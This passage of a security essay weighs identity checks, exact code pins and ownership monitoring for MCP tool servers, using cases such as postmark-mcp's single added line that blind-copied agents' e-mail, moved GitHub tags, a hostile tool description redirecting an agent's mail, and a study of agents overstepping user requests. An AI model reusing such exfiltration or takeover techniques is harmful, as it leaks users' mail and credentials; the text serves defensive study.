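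Legal identity matters more when a company wants someone to hold responsible for lost or stolen data. An administrator might require it for servers that handle mail or payments and accept a pseudonymous key for a calculator. This works only if the agent isolates the servers from each other. In Li and Gao's experiment, a hostile tool description from one server changed where the agent sent mail through another. A calculator connected to the same agent as Alice's mail server would therefore need the legal identity check too.

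## The case for tying approval to exact code and addresses

An identity check can't detect that the same publisher has turned hostile. On the rival view, a client should record the exact program files or server address the user approved, and ask again whenever these change. If what runs today is what somebody reviewed, it doesn't matter who owns the project now. When Alice sells her mail server, the buyer gains no control over the copies already on users' machines, and any version the buyer releases needs new approval. The client would also ask again before running a release from a thief, or from Alice herself if she decided to start reading her users' mail.

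Code is also easier to check than ownership. A client can compute a file's fingerprint and compare it with a stored one in a fraction of a second, but outsiders can't be sure who is using Alice's account. Each version has the same fingerprint on every machine, so one careful review can serve everyone who runs it. Bishop Fox, a security company, uses postmark-mcp as its main example and recommends that organisations with many tool servers keep an internal catalogue, fix each server's version there, and review the code again before moving to a newer one.

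### One added line in postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send e-mail such as receipts and password resets. In 2025 its parent company, ActiveCampaign, was developing an official tool server on GitHub that let agents send mail through Postmark. Postmark had not published this server on npm. On 15 September a developer using the account "phanpak" published a copy of the official code there under the official name, postmark-mcp. Spectra Assure Community's *postmark-mcp* preserves the npm description, "Universal Postmark MCP server using official SDK".

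The developer's account, phanpak, looked respectable. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, describes a software engineer from Paris who used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of genuine projects. According to The Hacker News, phanpak also maintained 31 other packages. The first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added a single line that blind-copied every e-mail the agent sent to an address at giftshop.club. The domain apparently belonged to another of the developer's projects, a shop for Paris-themed gifts. Recipients cannot see a blind copy, and the tool still delivered the message, so neither the user nor the model had reason to suspect a problem.

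Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour. Koi asked the developer to explain it and got no reply, but the developer soon deleted the package from npm. Koi published its findings on 25 September and warned that the deletion had not removed the copies on users' machines, which were still sending mail to giftshop.club.

Reports of the case disagree on several points. Koi warns that a tool can be safe for months before it turns malicious, but according to The Hacker News' dates, the fifteen good versions of this one appeared within about two days. NopalCyber, another security company, describes phanpak's account as compromised. Koi and Postmark report no account theft and treat the package's publisher as the attacker.

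The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News gives 1,643 in total. The figures are compatible because the package existed for only about ten days. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 e-mails were stolen a day by guessing that a fifth of the downloads represented active users, or about 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 messages a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* mentions 15,000 users, but a fifth of that would be 3,000, not 300, so the figure is probably a slip for 1,500. The attack may have affected few users. Dave Ferguson of the security company ReversingLabs suspected that it was only a test, since the official project on GitHub had two stars.

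Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) points out that anyone who ran the official server from GitHub was safe. Anyone who stayed on version 1.0.15 or earlier of the npm package was also safe. Postmark has since published its server on npm as @activecampaign/postmark-mcp, under a prefix that npm reserves for ActiveCampaign.

### How each check would have fared

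A client that remembered the publisher from the first approval would have accepted version 1.0.16 without a prompt, because the same account released all sixteen versions. If the releases had been signed, the key would have been phanpak's own. A user who looked up the developer would have found a real person with a real record. A stricter client could have checked at the first approval whether the publisher was Postmark, which might have exposed the copy. But npm had no official package to compare it with at the time, and many honest volunteers publish servers for services they don't own.

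A client that locked the package to the exact version first installed would have kept the earliest users on a harmless release. Digitpatrox's *Unofficial Postmark MCP npm silently stole users' emails*, a repost of a report by the news site BleepingComputer, puts downloads of the hostile version at around 1,500, which would be nearly all of the package's downloads. Many of those users may have first installed the package after 17 September. Such a client would have locked them to the hostile version and kept running it after it disappeared from npm.

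Only a review before the first approval would have protected them. The review could have been simple, because the package matched the official code on GitHub except for the added line. The argument for tying approval to exact code therefore depends on somebody having read the code, because a fingerprint records only that a user approved it.

### What a complete pin covers

A version number is the most familiar kind of pin, but it may not fix which code runs. On GitHub, a version number is often a tag, a label that points to one commit. The project's owner can move the tag to another commit. Heaton (2026), in *Tags move, so lock what your build pipeline runs*, describes a March 2025 attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a popular component of GitHub's automated workflows. The attacker moved every version tag to a malicious commit, and projects that used the component began printing their secrets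 in their build logs, although nobody had edited their configuration.

A commit's fingerprint, a string of 40 characters, identifies one exact version of the files and cannot be moved to another, but the client still has to check that the code it receives matches. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes a flaw in four coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A plugin's owner could name a branch after the approved commit, and the agent would fetch whatever was on that branch while the plugin still appeared to be pinned to the commit. Marketplaces could not fix this, according to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, so users had to update their agents.

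Even a pin that the client checks may cover only a small part of the program, because a tool server depends on other packages, which depend on others. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports a test by James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company. An administrator's workstation in Corelight's lab ran several tool servers, which made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall, in one week. The configuration named an exact release for each server, but over five weeks one of them ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the MCP development kit and the library that handles encryption.

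The cause was uvx, which downloads and runs Python packages, much as npx does for JavaScript. Some projects include a lock file, which lists every dependency with its exact version and fingerprint. For at least one community server, uvx ignored the project's lock file and chose dependencies afresh from PyPI whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, mostly from a stored copy rather than a new build, but the store held 19 builds of the same release, about one for every two days.

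If the rebuilds fall at random times, a malicious dependency that stays online for two hours has roughly a one-in-24 chance of reaching a machine that rebuilds every two days. The risk to a single user is low, but an attacker with thousands of potential victims would still reach many of them, and each would keep the malicious build until the next rebuild.

The problem is common. Lagermann reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's lab. The recommended installation for 23 of them fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or image build. Every administrator he had spoken to was using at least one such server, though he doesn't say how many administrators that was.

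npm has a similar gap. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, simulated a year in the life of 20,000 JavaScript packages and projects to see what would happen if each demanded exact versions of the packages it uses directly. It helped very little, because most dependencies are indirect. The median GitHub project used 11 packages directly and another 150 through them. Across the whole sample, the median number of dependency links open to automatic updates fell only from 65 to 60.

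In projects with more than 498 dependencies, the number of open links rose. npm normally looks for one version of a shared package that works for everything that needs it. Exact version requirements often conflict, so npm installs several versions side by side, and each can bring in further dependencies of its own. He and colleagues advise freezing the whole set with a lock file instead. But npm doesn't pass an ordinary lock file on to people who install a package. A user who starts Alice's server with npx at an exact version gets the release they approved, plus whatever dependency versions meet the requirements that day.

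The main kinds of pin therefore leave different things open:

| What the client records | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Package name with the tag "latest" | The name | The whole program |
| Exact version number | The named package, provided nobody can replace a published release | Its dependencies |
| Commit fingerprint, checked on arrival | The files in that commit | Dependencies stored elsewhere |
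| Lock file with fingerprints, installed once | The package and all its listed dependencies | Anything the server fetches while running |
| Address of a remote server | The place the client connects to | The operator and the whole program |

Corelight also tried a complete pin on five local servers. The team fixed each one to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with fingerprints, turned off update checks and had the assistant start the installed copy directly, without a launcher. Over the next two weeks the assistant started the servers 457 times, and each server's list of installed packages always matched the list from installation day. That result is expected when nothing in the process can fetch new code, so the test mainly shows that ordinary users could follow the procedure with existing tools. Comparing package lists would not reveal a file that somebody had altered on the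 machine, but a person with that access no longer needs the tool server.

### The cost in missed updates

Freezing a server's code also preserves its flaws. When Corelight froze one community server from its lock file, 40 of its packages were older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, including some that affected security. In the simulation by He and colleagues, projects that required exact versions and never updated them by hand averaged 2.7 dependencies with known flaws, compared with 2.1 for the others.

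A user who freezes a tool server at one version can miss security fixes. The MCP project's reference server for Git, the version-control program, has a setting meant to confine the agent to one repository. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) explains that, until version 2026.10.28, a file placed inside that repository could get the server past the limit. Someone who had frozen the server a month before that release would still have the flaw, even though the setting appeared to prevent it.

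The owner of a frozen copy may not hear about such a fix. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) notes that there is no vulnerability database for MCP servers and no standard configuration file where a scanner could find which servers an application uses. General databases such as OSV do record some tool servers, including postmark-mcp, but users can look up a server only if they know it is installed. Common advice also doesn't settle whether to freeze or update. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* tells users to keep their servers up to date and maintainers to pin the versions of their direct dependencies.

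Supporters of exact pins can answer that an old flaw is usually less dangerous than malicious code, which can do harm as soon as it runs. Many known flaws are hard to exploit, as He and colleagues acknowledge. This argument is convincing for a calculator that reads no outside text, but weaker for the archived Postgres server, whose flaw an outsider might have exploited through a company's chatbot.

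### Who reads the next version

Users eventually have to update, and then it matters again who wrote the new code. Lagermann says that the servers he maintains are checked nightly for known flaws and, if one is found, updated the next morning with a log of the changes. This is responsible maintenance, but a user who installs the update that day has probably not read the changed code in all its dependencies. They install it because they trust Lagermann, so they are still relying on the publisher's identity.

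One reply is to have somebody else read the changes. Docker pins each server in its catalogue of tool servers to a commit and handles every update as a separate proposal. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex examine the changes and label their risk, and a person makes the final decision. This kind of review can work. WordPress.org's automated review caught a backdoor in July 2026, and a reviewer who saw only the differences between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp would have had one suspicious line to consider. Other attackers hide their work better, as Jia Tan did at xz. Docker also warns that an agent that reads untrusted code cannot itself be fully trusted.

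Most servers get much less attention than this. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a July study in which existing scanners marked 96.89 percent of servers as risky, which the study's authors considered unreliable. Schipper's scanner puts 63 percent of servers in its lowest risk band. Schipper adds that security scores almost never indicate when nobody has read the source code. If a user approves a server based on such a score, an exact pin preserves code that nobody has examined.

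### Remote servers

For a remote server, the client can pin only the address, not the code. This is a large gap, because 35.9 percent of the version records that Kraishan collected from the official registry list a remote endpoint.

Tying approval to an exact address protects existing users against a false registry listing, or a colleague who swaps the address in a shared project file. It doesn't protect them against someone who takes over a lapsed domain or a company that buys Alice's hosting account, because the approved address stays the same. The rule can also warn the wrong users. If Alice moves her server to a better domain, users who follow her get a warning about an honest change, while those who stay get none if a stranger registers the old domain.

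A client can also store a fingerprint of the tool list it received at the first connection and ask for approval again if the list changes. The client would have to make this record itself because the registry has no field for tool definitions, and none of the 72,606 version records in Kraishan's census contains them. Like signed tool definitions, this check would catch a new owner who rewrites a tool's description, but not one who copies the postmark-mcp attack, which works without changing any description.

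If Alice has published her source code, a user can get around the problem by running a frozen copy of the server at home. The user then has to install security fixes, keep the machine running and store the mailbox credentials safely, and many people choose a remote server to avoid these jobs. This also doesn't work for a service whose value lies in the operator's own data, such as a company's customer records. And a local copy may still depend on somebody else's machines. A user who froze the official Postmark server would still send each e-mail through Postmark's service, which Postmark, or a company that bought it, could change at any time.

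## The case for watching for changes of control

Projects change owners for good reasons, and their code changes all the time. A client that checks only for Alice's key will accept whatever her buyer signs with it, but if it checks only whether her code has changed, it will ask the user about every bug fix. On a third view, an approval should last until there is evidence that somebody else has taken control. Registries and clients would keep looking for that evidence after the user approved a server. If they found any, they would suspend the server's standing permissions and stored credentials, tell the user what had changed, and ask for approval again.

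Much of the evidence of a change of control is public, so Alice doesn't have to sign anything and the user doesn't need a copy of her program. Watching therefore works for remote servers, and for neglected ones whose owners would never adopt a signing scheme. But the evidence is indirect. For example, a project's new maintainer may be a buyer, a thief or a friend who corrects the documentation.

### Signs of a new owner

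An outsider can look for at least seven signs:

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it misses | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account number behind an old name | A stranger has claimed a deleted or renamed account | Sale or theft of the account itself | Alice deleted her account and later opened a new one under the same name |
| Added or removed maintainer | A handover, or a gradual takeover like the one at xz | A buyer who uses the seller's login, or who buys the whole company | A volunteer joins the project |
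| Changed signing key | Somebody without the old key is publishing | A buyer or thief who has the old key | Alice replaces a lost key |
| New domain registration date | Somebody has registered a lapsed domain | Sale of a domain before it expires, or theft of the hosting account | Alice forgot to renew and bought the domain again |
| Moved endpoint | A new operator runs the service on other machines | A new operator who keeps the old address | Alice found a cheaper host |
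| Release after long silence | A newcomer has revived a neglected project, or a thief is using a dormant account | Takeover of a project with frequent releases | Alice finally had time to fix a bug |
| Archived repository | The owner has stopped maintaining the code | Any takeover that leaves the repository active | Development has moved elsewhere |

Some of these signs can appear well before any harm. The buyer of Essential Plugin opened a new directory account 88 days before adding the backdoor, so a customer who heard about the account in May would have had until August to look into the buyer or replace the plugin. Thefts leave much less time, only 14 minutes in the dforge-mcp case.

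Attackers can avoid some signs more easily than others. A buyer can ask Alice for her password and leave the list of maintainers unchanged. Someone who registers a lapsed domain, however, cannot avoid getting a new registration date in the public record. A client could therefore compare that date with the date the user approved the server. If the registration is more recent, the domain has lapsed since the approval and been registered again. Few honest owners would trigger this alarm, since most renew on time.

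An archived repository is the weakest sign of a change of control, because the owner may still hold every account. It is more useful as a reason to watch the other signs closely, since nobody else is likely to notice a newcomer. It also shows that nobody is fixing the code, which is a good reason to look for a replacement.

### Warnings about browser extensions

Users of browser extensions can already get a simple warning that an extension may have changed hands. Under New Management, a free Chrome extension, periodically checks the developer details listed in the Chrome Web Store for each installed extension and shows a red badge if they have changed. Chrome's own permission prompts only cover what an extension may do, so they don't flag a change of owner.

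In the QuickLens case, a user who compared the listings every day would have had about two weeks to remove the extension before the hostile update arrived. LayerX found that other extensions also changed owners shortly before turning malicious, which suggests that changes of owner are worth watching for. However, researchers noticed those extensions because they were malicious. Nobody knows how many extensions change hands and stay harmless, so it isn't clear how often a badge marking a change of owner would be a false alarm.

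The comparison also depends on what the store displays. If the buyer takes over the seller's developer account without changing its details, no badge appears. When a badge does appear, the user has only two names to judge by, and the new one may be a company the user has never heard of.

### How often registered servers change

For tool servers, the official registry is the obvious place to look for signs of a new owner. Kraishan's census of its 21,643 servers, published in September 2026, shows how often their entries change. The version records go back to September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and remote endpoints with those of the next. The 37,160 comparisons produced 16,627 changes:

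| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote endpoint added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote endpoint removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote endpoint moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |
| Hint for running the program changed | 311 | 3.5% |
| Connection method changed | 84 | 0.9% |
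| Package moved to another package registry | 13 | 0.1% |

In total, 51.1 percent of the servers changed in at least one of these ways. Kraishan classes 40.6 percent as having changed silently, meaning that the entry's identifiers stayed the same while its meaning or destination changed. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because every rewritten description counts as a silent change, and about nine in ten of the silently changed servers had one. These descriptions are the short summaries in registry entries, not the tool descriptions that a model reads.

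The 370 servers whose endpoints moved, in 441 events, matter more. Kraishan calls such a move the closest visible equivalent of a trusted server turning hostile, because the name stays the same while requests go to a different machine. The change affects new users and clients that look the address up again, but not clients that keep the old address in their configuration. If a stranger takes over the old host, the registry shows no trace of it.

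Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days and the mean was 10.3 days. Kraishan concludes that a review made at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. But a change within hours of the first listing looks more like a developer correcting a mistake than a sale. A watcher could reasonably ignore most changes in a server's first week and pay more attention to a server that moves after months at the same address.

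Kraishan found that a server's popularity, which users may rely on if they cannot watch it this closely, predicts serious weaknesses in its code little better than recent updates do. The correlation between a server's stars on GitHub and the number of weaknesses was close to zero. The scanner flagged serious weaknesses in 7.5 percent of the most popular tenth of servers, the lowest share of any tenth, and in 18.6 percent of the second-least popular tenth, the highest share. There was no steady trend in between. Stars had a modest protective effect once Kraishan allowed for the size and age of the code, but about half of the scanned servers had no stars.

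Silent changes were a better predictor. Servers with at least one had about three times the odds of a serious weakness. Kraishan suggests that careless development may cause both the changes and the weaknesses. If so, frequent changes would be an easily observed warning of poor code, but they would still provide little evidence of whether the server has a new owner.

The census identified no takeover, and Kraishan did not run any servers or contact their endpoints. Because the registry doesn't record tools, a server whose tools all changed would count as stable if its entry stayed the same. For about a third of the registry, a client cannot use GitHub to check the repository owner's number or see whether the code has been archived. These are the 2,548 entries whose repositories Kraishan could not find and another 4,453 that gave no usable GitHub repository.

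### The cost of false alarms

Kraishan recommends that the registry treat a move to another host as a breaking change that requires the user's consent again. The census gives an idea of how many alerts this would produce. For a company that uses 200 servers like the 8,900 with several versions, the expected number is:

200 × 441 ÷ 8,900 ≈ 10

These ten alerts would have come over the eleven months the census covers. The rate for a full year would be higher, since many servers joined the registry partway through. Broader rules would produce far more alerts for the same 200 servers:

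| Event that triggers an alert | Events in the census | Alerts for 200 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint moved to another host | 441 | 10 |
| Any change to remote endpoints | 2,516 | 57 |
| Any change to the description | 4,909 | 110 |
| Any change to packages | 9,202 | 207 |
| Any of these changes | 16,627 | 374 |

The last rule would interrupt somebody at the company more than once a day on average, although a few servers that publish constantly inflate the figures for the broader rules. An alert limited to moved endpoints would reach the company only ten times in eleven months, which is little work for a security team. A person with ten servers would get one about every two years.

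However, almost all the alerts would be false alarms. Nobody has measured how often moves are hostile, but suppose the rate is one in 1,000. Then 999 of every 1,000 alerts would be false, and a company with 200 servers would wait about a hundred times the length of the census period for a hostile move. At that rate, more likely than not, none of the 441 moves in the registry would be hostile, so the lack of a known case doesn't show that the rate is any lower. Even if one move in 100 were hostile, 99 percent of the alerts would be false.

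Whether checking changes of control is worthwhile depends on what the server can reach. If an employee needs 15 minutes to check each change, checking 1,000 of them takes 250 hours and catches at most one attack. A company might spend that time on servers that can reach its mail, but not on calculators. The employee also has to recognise the hostile change, perhaps after years of harmless ones, and a buyer who has Alice's accounts can answer questions in her name.

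A second sign can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 80 percent of hostile moves come with a new repository owner or a newly registered domain, but only 2 percent of honest moves do. If the client alerts the user only when both signs are present, about one alert in 26 would be real, instead of one in 1,000. At the census rate, the company with 200 servers would get an alert every four or five years. But the client would miss a fifth of the hostile moves, including any by a buyer who keeps Alice's accounts and old domain.

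The client can respond differently to different signs. It could log a moved endpoint for an administrator to read later, and suspend the server only if the domain is newer than the approval or the account number has changed. If only the endpoint has moved, the client could at least refuse to send the old credentials to the new host. The user would then have to sign in again, and the client could report the move in the sign-in prompt rather than add another prompt.

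### Planned checks in the official registry

The official registry's developers originally planned to watch for some of these signs. In an early FAQ, MCP Registry describes a daily check to catch transfers of the domains that publishers had used to prove their right to a namespace. If a domain failed the check, the registry would block new releases and keep older ones available with a warning.

The registry was also meant to store GitHub's permanent number for each repository and check for transfers daily. The stated response was to update the listing, with no mention of a warning. If Alice had sold her repository, the registry would have detected the transfer but might simply have directed users to the buyer.

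MCP Registry's *Repository References in server.json* explains that a repository's ID number should change if somebody deletes the repository and creates it again, so a registry can use the number to detect "resurrection attacks" on abandoned names. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Server Detail* (2025), a July draft of the entry format, required the number in any entry that named a repository.

That requirement was later dropped. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* reproduces the registry's live entry for SafeDep's own security tool, which uses a format dated October 2025 and has a repository address but no number. Logins have a similar gap. According to OSV's *GHSA 95c3 6vvw 4mrq*, when a publisher logs in through GitHub's automated workflows, the registry derives the publisher's rights directly from the owner's name in GitHub's token.

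The daily domain check got as far as draft code in *feat* (aphansal123, 2025), which proposed a job that would start at 2 a.m. and check domains ten at a time, through either their DNS settings or a file on their websites. It would retry after temporary faults and send a notification after three failures in a row. Waiting for three failures is sensible because a domain can fail one check when its server is briefly down, but it would also give a new owner up to three days before anyone was notified. The draft was part of a larger set of changes for verifying domains, which domdomegg had to resubmit that August in *Remote verification* after the original proposal was accidentally closed.

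The daily check probably never went into service. The proposed system verified domains with random tokens, while the current registry uses signing keys. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes proof of ownership only as a step publishers complete before publishing, and a later version of the MCP Registry's FAQ no longer mentions daily checks or repository transfers.

The project's code also suggests that the check is missing. The draft put its work in a folder called "verification". MCP Registry's spring 2026 listing of the project's internal code has folders for logins, the database and the validation of entries, among others, but none with that name. The project's outline on pkg.go.dev, a site that documents Go software, doesn't show one either. This isn't proof, because a check could be part of another component. But the working group's April 2026 charter, published by Model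 Context Protocol, also lists no such check among its current or planned work, although it includes namespace ownership in the group's responsibilities.

So if Alice's domain lapses today, her listing probably stays unchanged, with no warning, and whoever registers the domain can publish the next version of her server. PyPI checks the domains behind its users' email addresses every day, so this kind of check is practical for a registry.

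### Retirement notices without a successor

An honest owner could spare others some investigation by announcing a change of control. In September 2025 the registry's maintainers discussed what should happen when a publisher retires a server, and their meeting notes record a need for "where to go" information (MCP Registry, 2025).

In February 2026 the project added a way for publishers to announce a retirement. According to MCP Registry, a publisher can mark one version or a whole server as active, deprecated or deleted, and add a message of up to 500 characters. The entry also shows when the status last changed. The registry hides deleted servers from its ordinary listings but keeps deprecated ones visible. Alice could say in the message that she had sold her server, or that users should move to another one.

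The developers considered separate fields for a successor's name or address but left them out "to avoid complexity around chaining, trust transfer, etc." A client's developers might be tempted to make it read such a field and follow the link automatically. A thief with Alice's publishing rights could then send all her users to a hostile server by filling in one field. An honest successor might name another successor a year later, and the client would have to decide whether approval of the first server extended to the third. If the successor is named in a written message instead, a person has to read it and decide whether to switch.

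The drawback is that a client cannot reliably tell a sale from a retirement, a renaming or a security problem, because no status value indicates a new owner and an active server has no message. A field that clients displayed but never followed would avoid much of the danger and let an honest seller inform users who never visit the registry. It would not help if the seller chose to say nothing.

The notice is also only as secure as the right to publish, because anyone with that right can change the server's status in either direction. The registry erases the message when a server becomes active again. If Alice retires her server with a warning and a stranger later obtains her namespace, the stranger can restore the listing and delete the warning in one step, leaving only a new date for the status change. A return from retirement therefore deserves at least as much attention as a release after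 a long gap.

### Watching from outside the registry

A client or company can check the registry for changes without waiting for an alert. The maintainers' notes from October 2025 show that they considered several ways to notify other catalogues of changes, including news feeds and automatic messages. For the short term, they preferred a simpler method, in which other programs can request every entry that has changed since a given time. According to Model Context Protocol, catalogues that copy the registry should keep each server's status up to date, and the February change automatically included deleted servers in the results of these requests.

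A company could use the same method to protect its own users. It would save the entry for each approved server, check for changes every hour, and compare the old and new versions. This would reveal a moved endpoint or a retired server that had become active again. The company would have to check other public records for a domain's age or a GitHub account's number.

It would still miss changes to the tools. At the same October meeting, the maintainers discussed adding fixed lists of tools to registry entries, but they doubted that this would fully solve the security problem and thought it more useful for helping people find servers. The postmark-mcp attack supports their doubt because it needed no change to any tool description. Kraishan still recommends recording tool definitions for each version, because without them the registry cannot show even an obvious change, such as a calculator that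 starts requesting files.

Private catalogues have begun to fill this gap. PolicyLayer says its registry covers 32,000 servers and 510,000 tool versions, and scans them continuously. It also uses each server's npm prefix, repository organisation and domain as evidence of who publishes it, and labels the result verified, unverified or mismatched. A server might be labelled mismatched if a stranger obtained only Alice's domain, but probably not if a buyer received the domain, the npm account and the repository together.

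## Which check catches which takeover

Suppose that when a user approves a server, a careful client records the publisher's name and permanent account number, the signing key, the provenance of the package, a fingerprint of the code, the endpoint address, and the domain's registration date. If any of these later changes, the client asks the user to approve the server again before it runs new code or sends a credential. The table shows which takeovers would trigger this request, assuming the new party changes as little as it can.

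| Route | Readable name | Permanent account number | Signing key | Provenance | Exact code (local servers only) | Endpoint address | Watch on domain registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale with all keys | No | No | No | No | At next download | No | No |
| New co-maintainer | No | No | If the newcomer uses a separate key | If the newcomer builds releases elsewhere | At next download | No | No |
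| Stolen account | No | No | If the key is stored elsewhere | If the thief cannot change the repository | At next download | If the thief redirects the listing | If the thief used a lapsed e-mail domain |
| Compromised build system | No | No | If a maintainer rebuilds the package before signing | No | At next download | No | No |
| Re-registered account name | No | Yes | Yes | If it includes permanent numbers | At next download | If the stranger redirects the listing | No |
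| Expired endpoint domain | No | No | If every connection needs a new signature | No | No | No | Yes |
| Original owner turned hostile | No | No | No | No | At next download | No | No |

The readable name fails in every row because the new party can always keep it. Checking the exact code works best, but only if the fingerprint covers the whole program, and it raises a question about every bug fix. *ProbeID* (2026), which examines how tools behave when called, ran 18 local servers at exact versions. When the researchers reinstalled four of them from npm at the same version numbers, three tools behaved differently, possibly because dependencies had changed.

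Provenance can also help against a takeover by a new co-maintainer. If users of xz had accepted only archives that a build system made from the repository, Jia Tan could not have put the activating script in the release archive while keeping it out of the repository.

Which check catches a stolen account depends on which account was stolen. A thief with only a publishing token cannot produce the right provenance, but one with access to the repository can, as the GHAPPIER attack showed. A thief with only Alice's GitHub login cannot replace the program on her hosting account. To reach users of the remote server, that thief has to point the registry listing at another machine, and a client that looks up the listing again can notice the new address.

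A signature on a tool list does not stop someone who buys the server's expired domain. Anyone who connected to the server earlier could have saved the signed list, and the buyer can send that copy with the signature intact. To detect the buyer, the client would have to send a random number at each connection and require the publisher's signature on it.

Monitoring registration dates misses the sale of a domain that has not expired, and monitoring the owner's details might reveal the sale too late. anchor.host found that the public record for Essential Plugin's domain changed to a new name in Zurich on 30 August 2025, 22 days after the buyer planted the backdoor.

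### One calendar server, three takeovers

Nora, an invented developer, runs a remote calendar server called Daybook at mcp.daybook.example. Tom approves it on 10 January. His client stores a token for Daybook, and Nora's machine stores a credential that lets Daybook read and change his calendar, which another company hosts. The client has no copy of Daybook's program, so it records a fingerprint of the tool list.

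In the first version of the story, Nora loses the domain:

1. On 1 March her payment card fails and the registration expires. Tom's client soon gets connection errors. The domain watch reports the expiry, and the other checks find no change.
2. On 20 May, after the renewal and recovery periods, a stranger registers the domain. The watch reports a registration date four months later than Tom's approval.
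3. On 21 May the stranger starts a server at the old address, with a valid web certificate and a saved copy of Nora's signed tool list. The name, account number, tool list and address all match. The old signature is valid too, but the stranger cannot sign a new random number.

The client must check the date before it connects, because if it checked later that day, it would already have sent the token. The stranger would not receive the calendar credential, which is still on Nora's old machine, but Tom might supply a new one if the false Daybook prompted him to sign in again.

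In the second version, Nora pays for the domain but types her hosting password into a fake login page. That night the thief replaces the program and takes every user's calendar credential. The next morning, none of the checks reports a problem. Tom's client finds the same address, certificate and tool list, and Nora's name, account number and domain are unchanged. The provenance of her last build is valid, but it doesn't prove that the server is running that build. The thief can reuse the signed tool list if Nora keeps her signing key at home, and has the key itself if she put it on the server to sign each connection.

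Testing the server's behaviour would not help much. *ProbeID* found that four of its 18 servers could give different answers to the same call, including a weather server whose readings changed. Daybook's answers change whenever Tom makes an appointment, and they would look the same even if the thief kept a copy.

In the third version, Nora sells Daybook in June and hands over every account and key. All the checks report no change. In August the buyer adds a tool for sharing calendars, so the client prompts Tom to approve the new tool list. He sees a valid signature from the publisher he approved and has little reason to refuse. If the buyer instead leaves the tool list unchanged and copies everyone's appointments, Tom gets no prompt, just as he would get none if Nora copied them herself.

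### Whether an identity can be sold

An identity check is of little use against sales if buyers routinely take over the seller's accounts. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that approval of an agent skill applies to the skill's identity, not to a version of its content, so whoever changes the skill later inherits the approval.

Several of the known sales left a visible change before any harm, which gives identity checks some support. The buyer of Essential Plugin opened a new account, and the marketplace Flippa published a case study of the sale in July 2025, the month before the backdoor. The Hacker News reports that the e-mail address on QuickLens's Chrome Web Store listing changed to one at an unrelated domain. But these buyers had no reason to hide, since neither WordPress.org nor Google was warning users about new owners. Researchers also find it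 easier to reconstruct a sale that left traces.

Marketplaces such as Flippa could help settle this by publishing how often sellers hand over their existing accounts instead of transferring the project to the buyer's account. These figures would be more useful after a registry began announcing new owners. If many more buyers then took over old accounts, the announcements would mainly be reaching users of honestly run projects.

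### Whether a new owner is a reason for alarm

One side argues that users should worry about what a server does, and that a sale doesn't matter until the buyer changes the server's behavior. Most handovers are harmless, and at the rates calculated for moved endpoints, nearly every alert would be false.

The other side can point to harm that a new owner can do without changing any code. Before the Essential Plugin sale, ianatkins argued in a request to WordPress.org, *Notify users of changes to plugin ownership*, that a new owner may have a different privacy policy and share data differently, which a website's operator may have to disclose by law. This argument is stronger for remote servers, because Daybook's buyer has Tom's appointments and calendar credential on the first day, whereas the buyer of a local server gets nothing from existing users until they download a release.

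A registry could also respond to a new owner with extra review, which wouldn't alarm anyone. anchor.host criticizes WordPress.org for not doing this when there was a new committer, meaning someone newly able to release code. Such a review would have covered the Essential Plugin backdoor, which was in the new account's first change, but it would have missed Jia Tan, who contributed harmless work for two years.

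We lack a count of ordinary sales. Researchers could identify every plugin, extension and tool server on a marketplace that changed hands in one year, then follow them for two or three years alongside similar projects that did not. If one in 20 sold projects turned hostile, a warning at the time of sale would be easy to justify, but if only one in 5,000 did, extra code review would make more sense for most servers.

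### Whether users can judge a warning

All three approaches end by asking a person, and people often approve permission prompts they should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task with the agent, and partway through it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

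Anthropic used this result to justify a change to its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall over a session, since the stakes stayed the same throughout.

People without a software background did somewhat better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised an agent through a day of e-mail and travel, in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action approved 40 percent of those seven. In a second group, a model screened the actions first, and participants approved 46 percent. A third group wrote standing rules in advance but mostly chose "ask me", and approved 67 percent of the excess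 actions they were then asked about. Approval also varied by action. In the first group, 88 percent let the agent phone the airport, but only 21 percent let it announce the trip publicly.

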